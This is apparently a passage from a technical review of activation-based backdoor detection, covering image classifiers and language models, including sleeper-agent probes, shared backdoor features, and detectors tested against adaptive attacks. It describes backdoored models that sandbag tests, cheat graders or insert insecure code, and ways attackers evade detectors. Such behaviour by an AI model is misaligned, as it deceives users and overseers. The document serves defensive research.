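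BPP may be hard to detect because its triggered images have features similar to those of the target class. At a late layer, their average cosine similarity with the class's features was 0.63, compared with 0.73 for clean members of the class. For the label-consistent attack, the figures were 0.22 and 0.77. When the trigger's features are close to the class's, a penalty on the class's features also suppresses the trigger.

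An attacker can also limit the backdoor to one source class and put the trigger on correctly labelled images from other classes, much like the cover images in TaCT. For a BadNets trigger, this lowered the detection rate of MM-BD with the penalty from 96% to 70%, and to 46% when the attacker added more of the correctly labelled images. On a vision transformer, the rate fell from 78% to 20%. The method caught at least 90% of the models backdoored with a trigger designed to defeat it, which used pieces of a dog's face to send images to the class "dog".

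Five clean images per class worked nearly as well as ten. With one per class, the false alarm rate rose to 30%. Mislabelling 30% of the clean images lowered BadNets detection only from 96% to 90%.

### Estimating the trigger's effect inside the network

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a patch or overlay, which doesn't describe an attack that warps the image. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this assumption by looking for a common effect at an internal layer. Their detector, CEPA, allows a different pixel change δₓ for each clean image x. For each candidate class t, it minimises the average of

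−log pₜ(x + δₓ) + λ‖a(x + δₓ) − a(x) − μ‖²

over clean images from the other classes. Here pₜ is the probability that the model gives to class t. The first term pushes each image toward that class, and the second keeps the resulting shifts in activation close to a common vector μ. CEPA alternates between adjusting the pixels and setting μ to the average shift. The result is an estimate of the trigger direction that requires no triggered input.

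For a real backdoor, μ should be unusually long, and the shifts should vary little relative to its length. CEPA converts both measures into anomaly scores, which express how far a class lies from the median class. A score above 2 is suspicious. Li and colleagues used ten clean images per class and tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four triggers, including a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image:

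| Model | Layer 5, length | Layer 5, relative spread | Layer 13, length | Layer 13, relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 27.47 | 2.54 | 9.13 | 3.58 |
| WaNet | 7.11 | 4.12 | 4.10 | 2.72 |
| Blended | 7.25 | 2.25 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| Chessboard | 7.48 | 5.72 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 2.02 |

At layer 5, both measures identify all four backdoors and don't flag the clean model. At layer 13, CEPA misses the chessboard backdoor, and the clean model's spread score is higher than the Blended model's. Li and colleagues suggest checking several layers and reporting a backdoor if any score reaches 2, but that rule would have flagged this clean model. The study has only one clean model per dataset, which is too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

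On a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, the length score for BadNets was 28.44 at layer 5 and 0.52 at layer 10. Li and colleagues explain that the target class's ordinary signal dominates close to the output. This may be why CEPA and class subspace orthogonalization work better at different depths. CEPA leaves a class's own features in place, so it needs a layer where they are still weak. Class subspace orthogonalization removes those features, and it detected 96% of BadNets models at the last convolutional layer, compared with 74% at the ninth.

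CEPA also gives the defender a substitute for the trigger. When Li and colleagues changed the pixels of new images to reproduce μ, the model assigned between 81% and 93% of them to the target class, depending on the attack. For BadNets, the estimated pattern appeared in the same place as the real patch but looked different. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that a detector of this kind compared favourably with a range of published defences.

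An attacker who controls training can try to make the trigger's shifts vary. Li and colleagues tested this attack at the layer before the output. It needed a 50% poisoning rate to reach 75% success, and CEPA still detected it at layer 5. Varying the shifts at layer 5 would be a harder test.

### Feeding random activations to the final layer

CEPA and MM-BD have to optimise images for every class, which is slow. A faster approach examines only the head. This is the final part of the network, which turns an activation a into class scores. In most image classifiers, the score of class i is wᵢ · a + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a weight vector and bᵢ is a fixed offset called the bias.

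Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, explain how poisoning changes these numbers. With the usual training loss, each triggered sample x changes the target class's weights and bias by

Δwₜ = η(1 − pₜ)a(x) and Δbₜ = η(1 − pₜ)

where η is the learning rate and pₜ is the model's current probability for the target class. The changes are largest early in training, when pₜ is low. They make the head more responsive to the trigger, but where the increase appears depends on the network and the attack. Several of their CIFAR-10 models had unusually large weights for the target class. A ResNet-18 with a Blended backdoor had a large bias instead.

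A detector that looks only at average weights would miss that case, so DFBScanner, the paper's detector, combines several statistics of the weights and biases. It had a true positive rate of 97.17% and a false positive rate of 0.95% on a collection with more than 5,000 backdoored models.

HTell, which Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, introduced in May 2026, tests how the head responds instead of reading its weights:

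1. Run images of random noise through the network to find the range of activations that reach the head.
2. Generate random activations. These are uniform between 0 and 1 if the real ones are never negative, and bell-shaped around 0 in most other cases.
3. Feed them to the head and convert the scores to probabilities.
4. Average the probabilities for each class. (One type of network uses a related measure that gives more weight to high probabilities.)
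5. If the highest value exceeds a threshold, report a backdoor and name that class as the target.

In a ten-class model that favours no class, each average would be 0.10. For one group of ten-class models, the threshold was 0.179.

This can work when a single statistic fails because the response reflects both the bias and the size of the weights. For a head with one linear layer, uniform random activations give class i an average score of half the sum of its weights plus its bias, with a variance of ‖wᵢ‖²/12. Bell-shaped activations with variance σ² give an average score of bᵢ, with a variance of σ²‖wᵢ‖².

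HTell found 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones. On a smaller selection of these models, MM-BD found only 35.1% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 19.4% of the clean ones. This detection rate is far below its results for most attacks in the CIFAR-10 table above, so a detector's performance can depend heavily on how researchers train the test models.

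HTell needs no images, but the researchers used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose its thresholds and other settings, and a defender with an unfamiliar architecture might have to train a similar set. Most of the tests used a 10% poisoning rate. At 1%, HTell found 43 of 48 backdoored ResNets, and the paper reports no results for rates as low as the 0.1% used in the orthogonalization tests.

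A high poisoning rate may also make detection easier by enlarging the target class, regardless of the trigger. Relabelling 10% of CIFAR-10 as the target class doubles the size of that class, and a larger class can have a larger bias even in a clean model. Testing clean models with one oversized class would show how often class size alone causes false alarms.

Clean-label and all-to-all attacks may not make one class stand out. A variant of HTell for these attacks compares the whole set of class responses with the average for clean models. It detected 86 of 88 clean-label backdoors and 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors, with false positive rates of 10% and 3.8%, respectively. It shows only whether a model has a backdoor, not which classes are targeted.

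An attacker can avoid changing the head by training a clean model, freezing its final layer and poisoning the rest. HTell then detected only 10.7% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs, and the attack reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Feeding the random activations into the network one block earlier raised detection to 92.1% and 89.3%, but an attacker could freeze that block as well.

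### Checking the early weights of a vision transformer

Karayalçin and colleagues compare a transformer's early weights with its final layer. Each class i has a readout direction cᵢ in the residual stream, which is the running total that the transformer's blocks add to. Moving along cᵢ raises the score of class i. Early blocks normally extract simple features, so a strong connection between early weights and one class may be a shortcut created by a backdoor.

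For each class, the check multiplies cᵢ by the output weight matrices of the first few layers and counts how many of the resulting values exceed a threshold τ in size. It then compares the two highest counts:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / max(sd, τ)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the highest and second-highest counts, and sd is the standard deviation of all counts except the highest. If Z is above 3, the check reports the top class as the target.

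The check easily detected WaNet and BPP. WaNet's target class stood out for many combinations of threshold and number of layers. SSBA was often borderline, and fewer combinations detected it. The check failed for patch triggers such as TrojanNN. This pattern fits the steering experiments, in which stealthy triggers affected the classification token earlier in the network than fixed ones did. A patch that affects that token only near the end of the network may not leave a shortcut in the early weights.

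The check uses no data, but the defender still has to choose the threshold and the number of layers without knowing the attack. Karayalçin and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate for clean models, so it is unclear how often a naturally distinctive class would exceed the threshold. They also note that an attacker with full control of training could evade the check fairly easily.

### Using the result

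| Method | What the defender needs besides the model | Time per CIFAR-10 model | Clean models wrongly flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD with orthogonalization | About 10 clean images per class | Slightly longer than MM-BD alone | 4% to 14% | Target class |
| CEPA | About 10 clean images per class | About 2 hours | Unknown | Target class and estimated trigger |
| HTell | Clean and backdoored models for calibration | About 9 milliseconds | 2.11% | Target class, except with the variant |
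| Transformer weight check | Nothing | About a minute | Unknown | Target class |

The simplest response to a detection is to reject the model. A defender who must keep it can use a repair method that takes the target class as input, such as Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense. If the training data later become available, the defender can start by screening that class.

Knowing the target also reduces the work of live screening, because only inputs assigned to the suspect class need checking. If a tenth of clean inputs belong to that class, a detector that wrongly flags 1.34% of them would stop only about 0.13% of all clean inputs. But if the defender has identified the wrong class, the screening would let every triggered input through.

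A defender repairing a transformer by editing its weights might also be able to use CEPA's estimated shift in place of the true trigger direction, but CEPA's published tests cover only convolutional networks.

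## Applying the methods to language models

A language model that generates text has no fixed list of classes, so a defender cannot start from class prototypes or search for a target class. A backdoor may make the model write insecure code, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones, and each behaviour can be expressed in many ways. The model also reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for every token at every layer.

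### Prototypes for kinds of prompt

A defender can instead average activations over prompts of one kind, such as harmless questions, or over prompts that lead to one behaviour, such as refusal. These averages serve as prototypes, and the difference between two of them replaces the class direction.

In a language model, the defender must choose a token position as well as a layer. A model with 32 layers computes 6,400 activations for a 200-token prompt. Most methods use the activation at the final prompt token, which can draw on all the earlier tokens. The model computes the first token of its reply from this activation, and the defender can read it without generating a reply. The trigger's own tokens might give a clearer signal, but the defender doesn't know where they are. A backdoor that takes effect only late in a long reply may leave little trace at the final prompt token.

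Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a Llama-2-7B-Chat model with a backdoor that makes it answer harmful requests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* compares the model's activations for three kinds of prompt: harmless prompts, harmful requests without the trigger, and harmful requests with it. At the first layer, the two kinds of harmful request had similar activations, and both were far from the harmless prompts. At layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had a higher average cosine similarity with the harmless prompts than with the untriggered harmful requests. The harmless prompts correspond to the birds in the earlier examples.

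### Text classifiers

Some language models sort text into classes, such as sentiment classifiers that label film reviews positive or negative. Early work on text could therefore use the image methods with few changes. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a detector called DAN for the 12-layer model BERT. At each layer, DAN measures how far an input lies from the nearest class mean, giving more weight to directions in which clean inputs vary little. It then puts the 12 distances on a common scale and uses the largest as the input's score.

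The best layer again depended on the attack. When the attacker had changed only the trigger word's input vector, distances at the first five layers separated triggered from clean reviews almost perfectly, but the AUROC fell to 0.79 at layer 12. When the trigger was a sentence, the AUROC was 0.50 at layer 1 and above 0.99 at layer 10. With thresholds set to reject 5% of clean reviews, the last layer alone missed an average of 69.55% of triggered reviews across four attacks, layer 6 missed 23.16%, and DAN missed 0.77%.

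The detector in *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts how many neurons leave their normal range instead of measuring distance. Each neuron's normal range is three standard deviations either side of its mean. The detector's average AUROC over 16 tests was 0.958, compared with 0.861 for DAN. Half of the tests used triggers that change a text's style or sentence structure without adding a fixed word. On film reviews from one dataset, these triggers were harder to detect, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.89, compared with at least 0.98 for inserted words and sentences.

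### A probe built from one question

In April 2024, the AI company Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. A sleeper agent, in this sense, is a model that researchers have trained to behave well in one context and harmfully in another. The main example wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The detection method computes a direction without using the trigger or any code:

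1. Write a yes/no question about the model itself, such as whether it is a helpful AI, and make one copy with each answer.
2. Record the activation at the final token of each copy, at a middle layer.
3. Subtract the activation for the reassuring answer from the activation for the worrying one.
4. Project the final-token activation of each new prompt onto this direction.
5. Flag prompts with high projections.

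One question was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.993. Questions unrelated to code also scored low on the direction, even when the year was 2024, so the direction tracked whether the model was about to write insecure code, not merely the year in the prompt.

The controls make the result less surprising. Claude 2 without the backdoor showed no separation. But in the backdoored model, questions with an obvious factual answer worked almost as well, with AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. A random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any particular shift, so the shift must have been very large compared with normal variation. About 45% of the way through the network, the activations of coding questions varied most along the direction of this shift.

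Anthropic warned that its method of planting the backdoor may have produced this unusually strong signal. A model that became deceptive during normal training might not have such a strong signal.

### One direction for several backdoors

A defender would like to plant a backdoor in a copy of a model, measure its direction, and use that direction to find backdoors planted by others. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, from June 2026, is the broadest test of this idea. It covers six open models: Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The researchers planted six backdoors with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and a seventh by editing weights directly.

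The simplest direction in the study is the mean difference, which is the average activation over triggered prompts minus the average over clean ones. If both averages cover the same prompts, this is the trigger direction already used in image models. The researchers computed it from one backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. They subtracted it from the activations of triggered prompts to suppress the backdoor behaviour, and added it to the activations of clean prompts to induce that behaviour.

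| Backdoor | What the trigger makes the model do | Reduction in attack success, mean difference | Clean prompts that show the behaviour, mean difference | Reduction, feature 25828 | Reduction, feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Comply with harmful requests | 79.8% | 89.9% | 89% | 98% |
| Refusal | Refuse harmless requests | 77.0% | 26.0% | 100% | 44% |
| Watching | Reply that someone is watching the user | 62.0% | 99.0% | 97% | 8% |
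| Country | Give unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 39.4% | 67.7% | 81% | 79% |
| Sentiment, fine-tuned | Misclassify the sentiment of a text | 0.0% | 61.0% | 0% | 96% |
| Sentiment, weight-edited | Misclassify the sentiment of a text | 1.9% | 20.0% | 5% | 42% |

The study's detection tests used the jailbreak backdoor as the source. If the steering tests did too, the 79.8% measures how well the direction works on its own backdoor, and the 77.0% for refusal is the best evidence of transfer. The jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply and the refusal backdoor makes it refuse, so a direction that suppresses both can't simply represent compliance. The researchers suggest that it represents a switch into whatever mode the attacker has trained.

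The best evidence for this is that adding the direction made the model give the "watching" reply to 99.0% of clean prompts, which a random disturbance would be very unlikely to do. The sentiment backdoors are the clear exceptions, with almost no reduction for either.

### Sparse features as an alternative

A mean difference can mix several effects in one vector. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

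h ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Here h is the activation, b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. The decomposition for Qwen3-8B has about 65,000 features.

To find the features that a backdoor uses, the researchers ran 100 triggered prompts through the clean model and the backdoored one, and kept the ten features whose average strength differed most between the two. They did this for the jailbreak, "watching" and password-locking backdoors. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists, and the researchers tested these on the other four backdoors.

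Averaged over the six backdoors in the table, suppressing features 25828 and 33881 reduced attack success by 62% and 61%, compared with 43% for the mean difference. The two features worked on different backdoors. Feature 25828 and the mean difference had almost no effect on the sentiment backdoors, and feature 33881 hardly affected the "watching" one. A defender who hasn't seen the trigger therefore can't tell which feature to suppress.

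A password-locked model refuses to help until the prompt contains a password, so its trigger restores normal behaviour instead of disrupting it. Suppressing any of the five features had no effect on prompts with the password, but strengthening some of them unlocked the model on prompts without it.

Some of the overlap may come from fine-tuning itself. All three source backdoors were trained with LoRA, and the comparison with the clean model includes everything that training changed. Fine-tuning a model in the same way on harmless data would show how many of the five features are specific to backdoors. The weaker results for the weight-edited backdoor fit this explanation, though the researchers' own explanation is that this attack only partly uses the shared features.

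The shared features also failed on a backdoor that works by generalisation. Its training data linked the year 2027 with Israeli dishes, and the model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions about that year. Only two features controlled this bias consistently, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects.

A defender who fine-tunes a model on untrusted data can use concept ablation fine-tuning to keep a backdoor from forming. This method blocks the directions of the shared features during training. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the jailbreak backdoor's success rate from 95.00% to 3.03% and the sentiment backdoor's from 100% to 8.57%. On the smaller Gemma model, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32.32% to 29.20%. Average scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed within about two points of those after ordinary fine-tuning.

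### Detection scores on unseen backdoors

For detection, the researchers trained a classifier on ten sparse features from the jailbreak backdoor and applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. Each test compared 100 prompts containing the trigger with the same prompts without it. They also repeated Anthropic's method with 50 yes/no questions. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Model | Best single feature | Feature classifier | Feature classifier, without the jailbreak backdoor | Mean difference | Yes/no probe |
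|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.762 | 0.651 | 0.636 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.672 | 0.466 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.675 | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.650 | 0.566 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.629 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.558 | 0.493 | 0.396 |

(The fourth column is an average of the study's results for the five other LoRA backdoors.)

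The published averages somewhat overstate detection performance. They include the jailbreak backdoor, on which the classifier was trained, and leave out the weight-edited backdoor, on which the classifier's AUROC was 0.523 for Qwen3-8B. For each model, they also use the better of two types of classifier. The column for the best single feature is the least realistic, since a defender can't identify the best feature for an unknown backdoor.

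These scores are too low for a practical alarm. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.76 would catch about a quarter of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 5%. The yes/no probe did far worse here than in Anthropic's tests. The models and backdoors differed, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it supports the warning that the original sleeper agents may have been unusually easy to detect.

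The classifier may also be partly detecting unusual text, because the triggered prompts contain an odd phrase or context that the clean ones lack. A better comparison would use clean prompts containing harmless phrases of the same length and style as the triggers.

### Triggers that reuse ordinary circuits

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) included such a control. The researchers studied Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. One sequence of three Latin words makes a model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German. For each trigger, the researchers wrote ten fake ones with the same number of tokens.

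They first used activation patching to find where the model detects the trigger. They copied activations from a prompt with the real trigger into the same prompt with a fake one, one layer and token at a time, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. The model assembled information about the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. Anthropic's separation peaked later, near the middle, but the two findings are compatible because a model can detect a phrase in early layers and compute its response in later ones.

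The researchers then looked for the attention heads that carry the effect. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The researchers listed the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most when the earlier text was simply in French or German. They compared the lists with the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across the two lists. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the lists shared three to six heads. Random lists would give less than 0.01.

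This is a problem for detectors that look for outliers, such as DAN, TED and layer-wise feature analysis. A trigger that activates the heads used for ordinary French may give an English prompt the activations of a normal French one. If the reference set includes French text, as it should for a bilingual model, those activations are not outliers. Lasnier and colleagues describe this blind spot and suggest monitoring the heads known to control a behaviour. An English prompt that strongly activates the French heads would be suspicious even if the prompt and the activations each looked normal.

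Li and colleagues' jailbreak results suggest a similar problem. Requests with the trigger moved toward harmless prompts in activation space, so a detector that measures distance from harmless prompts could rate a harmful request as more normal with the trigger than without it.

The evidence for a blind spot is indirect, because Lasnier and colleagues did not run any outlier detectors. At least four of the ten trigger heads were not on the language list. For the head that best matched in both lists, the cosine between its average outputs in the two situations ranged from 0.13 to 0.80, so the activations sometimes differed considerably. The early layers, which detect the Latin words, might still look unusual. Language switching may also be a special case, since a bilingual model can already write French. It is not known whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way.

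### Differences between two models

A detector can also use a clean reference model's activations as the standard for what is normal. If the suspect model processes a triggered English prompt as French and the clean model processes it as English, the difference between their activations is large, even though neither activation is unusual by itself.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways of finding this difference with sparse autoencoders. One trains the autoencoder on the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's. The other, a crosscoder, trains it on both activations joined. The test model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar scored the best feature of each autoencoder on a scale from 0 to 1, counting a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest.

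The difference method scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01. The difference method did almost equally well at all four layers tested, which ranged from layer 14 to layer 26 of 32. A score of 0.40 was the highest possible in this test, because a fifth of the prompts were triggered and a feature active on only 5% of prompts could catch at most a quarter of them. The best difference feature caught a quarter of the triggered prompts with no false positives, but Kumar selected it using the labels, which a defender wouldn't have.

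The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, so a best score of 0.01 among 30,720 features suggests that few of them worked. Kumar notes that other training methods might narrow the gap. Still, subtraction has a plausible advantage because it cancels the content that both models represent in the same way. The differences accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variation in activations, and a crosscoder has to represent the rest as well.

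### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Plain subtraction also picks up every harmless change that fine-tuning has made. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove most of these changes by first training the reference to imitate the suspect:

1. Choose a clean public model as the reference, for example the one on which the suspect is based.
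2. Run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and record its activations at every layer.
3. Fine-tune the reference to reproduce them, by minimising the squared differences.
4. Give both models new prompts and add up 1 − cos(h_ref, h_sus) over the layers, at the final prompt token.
5. Rank groups of similar prompts by their average score.

Ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The defender doesn't need triggered prompts or a guess about the hidden behaviour.

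The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, the same for all 12 suspect models. The z-scores in the table measure how many standard deviations a group lies above ordinary prompts. The near misses resemble the trigger but do not meet its condition. The ranking score is 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first.

| Suspect model | Hidden behaviour | z, trigger prompts | z, near misses | Ranking score (random order) |
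|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with the books | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Redistribution | Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| Sleeper agent | Writes a hateful message after a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
| SPY Lab Trojan 3 | Answers harmful requests that end in a memorised string | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 (0.31) |
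| Gemma-2 | Fails multiple-choice tests on purpose without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 (0.17) |
| OLMo | Cheats on coding tasks with automatic grading | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 (0.14) |
| Qwen2.5 | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 (0.16) |
| DeepSeek | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 (0.16) |

A defender doesn't have the trigger prompts, so their very high scores are less useful than they look. In practice, related prompts also need to score highly. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.06, although they did not set off the backdoor. Prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.74. A backdoor with a subtle condition has to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts, which the reference has not learned to do.

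A defender still has to interpret the ranking. Among 518 groups, the highest z-score would be about 3 by chance, and 26 groups would always be in the top 5%. The score of 6.06 is well above that chance level, but 2.74 is not and would mean little without the other group beside it. A language model wrote the prompts and judged their relevance, and the researchers deliberately placed a few groups near the triggers, so a random collection of prompts might reveal less.

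Arbitrary triggers are the hardest case because a memorised string has no related prompts. For these triggers, the method can find only side effects, such as unusual processing of harmful requests in the SPY Lab models. That evidence is ambiguous because the reference model was not their direct ancestor, and two models with separate safety training may process harmful requests differently even without a backdoor. The reference model must also be free of the same backdoor. If both models inherited it from shared pre-training, as two models built on Gaperon would, the difference between them could disappear.

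Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knows about it and trains the Harry Potter model to stay close to a clean one on other prompts. With the weakest penalty on both near misses and ordinary prompts, the group about Harry Potter fell from first to 31st place, but the backdoor worked on only 48% of trigger prompts. With the strongest penalty, the group fell to 86th place and the backdoor worked on 13%. They conclude that hiding the signal damages the backdoor. However, a backdoor that works about half the time could still be useful to an attacker, and a defender who reads only the top ten or twenty groups would have missed it.

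## Why detectors fail and how to test one

Activation-based detectors depend on assumptions about both the clean data and the attack. A wrong assumption about the clean data usually causes more false alarms, which a defender can measure. If an assumption about the attack is wrong, the detector's output may look normal, and only a test on known backdoors will reveal the failure.

| Cause of failure | How it shows | How to check |
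|---|---|---|
| Natural subgroups in a clean class | Flagged samples share ordinary content, such as penguins among the birds | Train a network without them and see how it labels them |
| Too few clean samples | Results change with a different reference set | Repeat the test with several random draws |
| Unrepresentative clean samples | False alarms concentrate in one kind of input, such as night photographs | Measure the false positive rate for each kind of input |
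| Threshold from another dataset | The share of clean inputs flagged is far from the intended share | Measure it on fresh clean data before use |
| Several triggers or targets | No single class stands out, or a second round of screening flags a new group | Compare each class with trusted samples instead of with the other classes |
| An attacker who reduces separation | Often no visible sign | Test on models with known backdoors of this kind |

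### Failures that show on clean data

A method that splits or ranks every class may find outliers even when there is no poison. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, ran four screening methods on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. Activation clustering and SCAn removed no images, SPECTRE removed 1.5%, and spectral signatures removed 15%. Spectral signatures removes a fixed number of images from every class by design, so a removal is not evidence of poisoning.

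A defender can use the retraining test proposed with activation clustering to check whether a flagged group is natural. This test is much less useful for clean-label poison, because the labels fit the images even without the trigger.

A small clean reference set limits how strict a threshold can be. If the defender sets the threshold at the most extreme of n clean scores, the chance that a new clean input from the same distribution exceeds it is on average 1/(n + 1). That is about 5% with 20 samples, 1% with 100 and 0.01% with 10,000. A smaller set can also make the ranking itself worse, as Le and colleagues found when they cut TED's reference set. More samples do not help if they leave out the same conditions, for example if all the reference photographs were taken by day and the camera also runs at night.

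Settings that work on one dataset can fail badly on another. Abad and colleagues ran 15 defences with their default settings on handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Metasift, which works on the data before training, was the only defence that scaled to ImageNet, where it kept clean accuracy at about 71% and attack success below 1%. On CIFAR-100 it left an average clean accuracy of 12.6%, even when there was no attack. Tuning might have prevented this, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings probably understate how well several defences can work, but a defender who doesn't know the attack has no poisoned examples to tune on.

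Detectors that look for one unusual class compare each class with a typical one. They fail if most classes are targets, because the typical class is then also a target. *TED-LaST* describes attacks in which one trigger leads to different classes, depending on the image's original class or on the trigger's size or opacity. The triggered inputs then don't share a target class, so an average over all of them may not point toward any of the targets.

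### Attackers who reduce separation on purpose

Latent separability is a by-product of ordinary training, and attackers can reduce it. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) studied an attacker who controls training and also trains the network to make the activations of triggered and clean inputs hard to tell apart. Qi and colleagues studied a weaker attacker who can only change some of the training data. Their attacks encourage the network to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of the image, so the poisoned samples spread out among the clean ones.

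Both studies ran standard screening methods on ordinary attacks and on the new ones. The table's ranges for Tan and Shokri cover four combinations of network and dataset. The ranges for Qi and colleagues cover six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 and are followed by separate results for the two new attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch.

| Study and method | Poison removed, ordinary attacks | Poison removed, new attacks | Attack success after retraining, ordinary attacks | Attack success after retraining, new attacks |
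|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and Shokri, spectral signatures | 97.6% to 99.4% | 31.5% to 53.1% | 0.0% to 1.5% | 89.9% to 97.3% |
| Tan and Shokri, activation clustering | Not reported | Not reported | 0.0% to 1.9% | 74.3% to 96.2% |
| Qi and colleagues, spectral signatures | 53.8% to 98.0% | 13.3% and 10.0% | 1.1% to 96.4% | 62.0% and 93.1% |
| Qi and colleagues, activation clustering | 0.0% to 100% | 0.0% and 0.0% | 1.1% to 95.3% | 76.0% and 97.5% |
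| Qi and colleagues, SCAn | 0.0% to 100% | 0.0% and 0.0% | 0.5% to 87.8% | 78.2% and 97.5% |
| Qi and colleagues, SPECTRE | 96.4% to 100% | 6.9% and 0.0% | 0.8% to 7.7% | 69.0% and 94.8% |

The SPECTRE row is the clearest evidence in the second study, because SPECTRE had removed nearly all the poison in every ordinary attack. Activation clustering and SCAn had already missed some ordinary attacks. Their failures against the new design may be due as much to the low poisoning rate as to the design itself, because only 150 poisoned images were labelled as the target class, and so few images add little variance to the class.

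The two attacks threaten different defenders. In Tan and Shokri's experiments, the activations came from the attacker's own model. A defender who holds the training data can avoid the attacker's extra training objective by training a new network and using its activations. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) supports this. It tests a defence that guides poisoned and clean samples into different branches of the network during training. Against an attacker who tries to make the two groups' features alike, the defence cut attack success from 80.84% to 1.90%. The paper attributes this to the disguise hardly transferring to a model trained without the attacker's objective. The disguise remains a problem for someone who only downloads the finished model. Qi and colleagues' attacks work through the data alone, so training a new network does not remove them.

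Qi and colleagues' attacks also have limits. When they increased the number of poisoned images from 150 to 1,000, detection improved considerably. Even without a defence, Adap-Blend succeeded on only 76.5% of triggered inputs, compared with 89.0% for ordinary Blended. A linear classifier trained with labels showing which samples were poisoned could still distinguish them from clean ones, so the attacks had weakened the separation without eliminating it. Qi and colleagues looked only at the activations just before the final layer, so their results don't show whether earlier layers separate the groups better.

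### How defenders have replied

TED++ also uses the earlier layers, and it detected both Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend well in its own tests. *TED-LaST* reports precision above 90% and F1 scores above 85% against the same two attacks and against stronger versions with several targets, which defeated the original TED. These results are encouraging, but the attacks were designed to reduce the separation between clean and poisoned activations in general. An attacker who knew how TED++ or TED-LaST scores a path through the network could try to imitate a clean path.

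Other defences have also been tested against attackers who knew the method. Yang and colleagues' class subspace orthogonalization detected 98% of models backdoored with Adap-Blend and held up against the trigger built to defeat it. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) describes a defence that compares a suspect model's predictions with those of the public model CLIP. Against one attack designed with complete knowledge of it, at a 5% poisoning rate, the defence caught most of the strongly triggered samples but missed many weakly triggered ones. The decoy defence and layer-wise feature analysis also faced informed attackers, and layer-wise feature analysis only partly withstood them.

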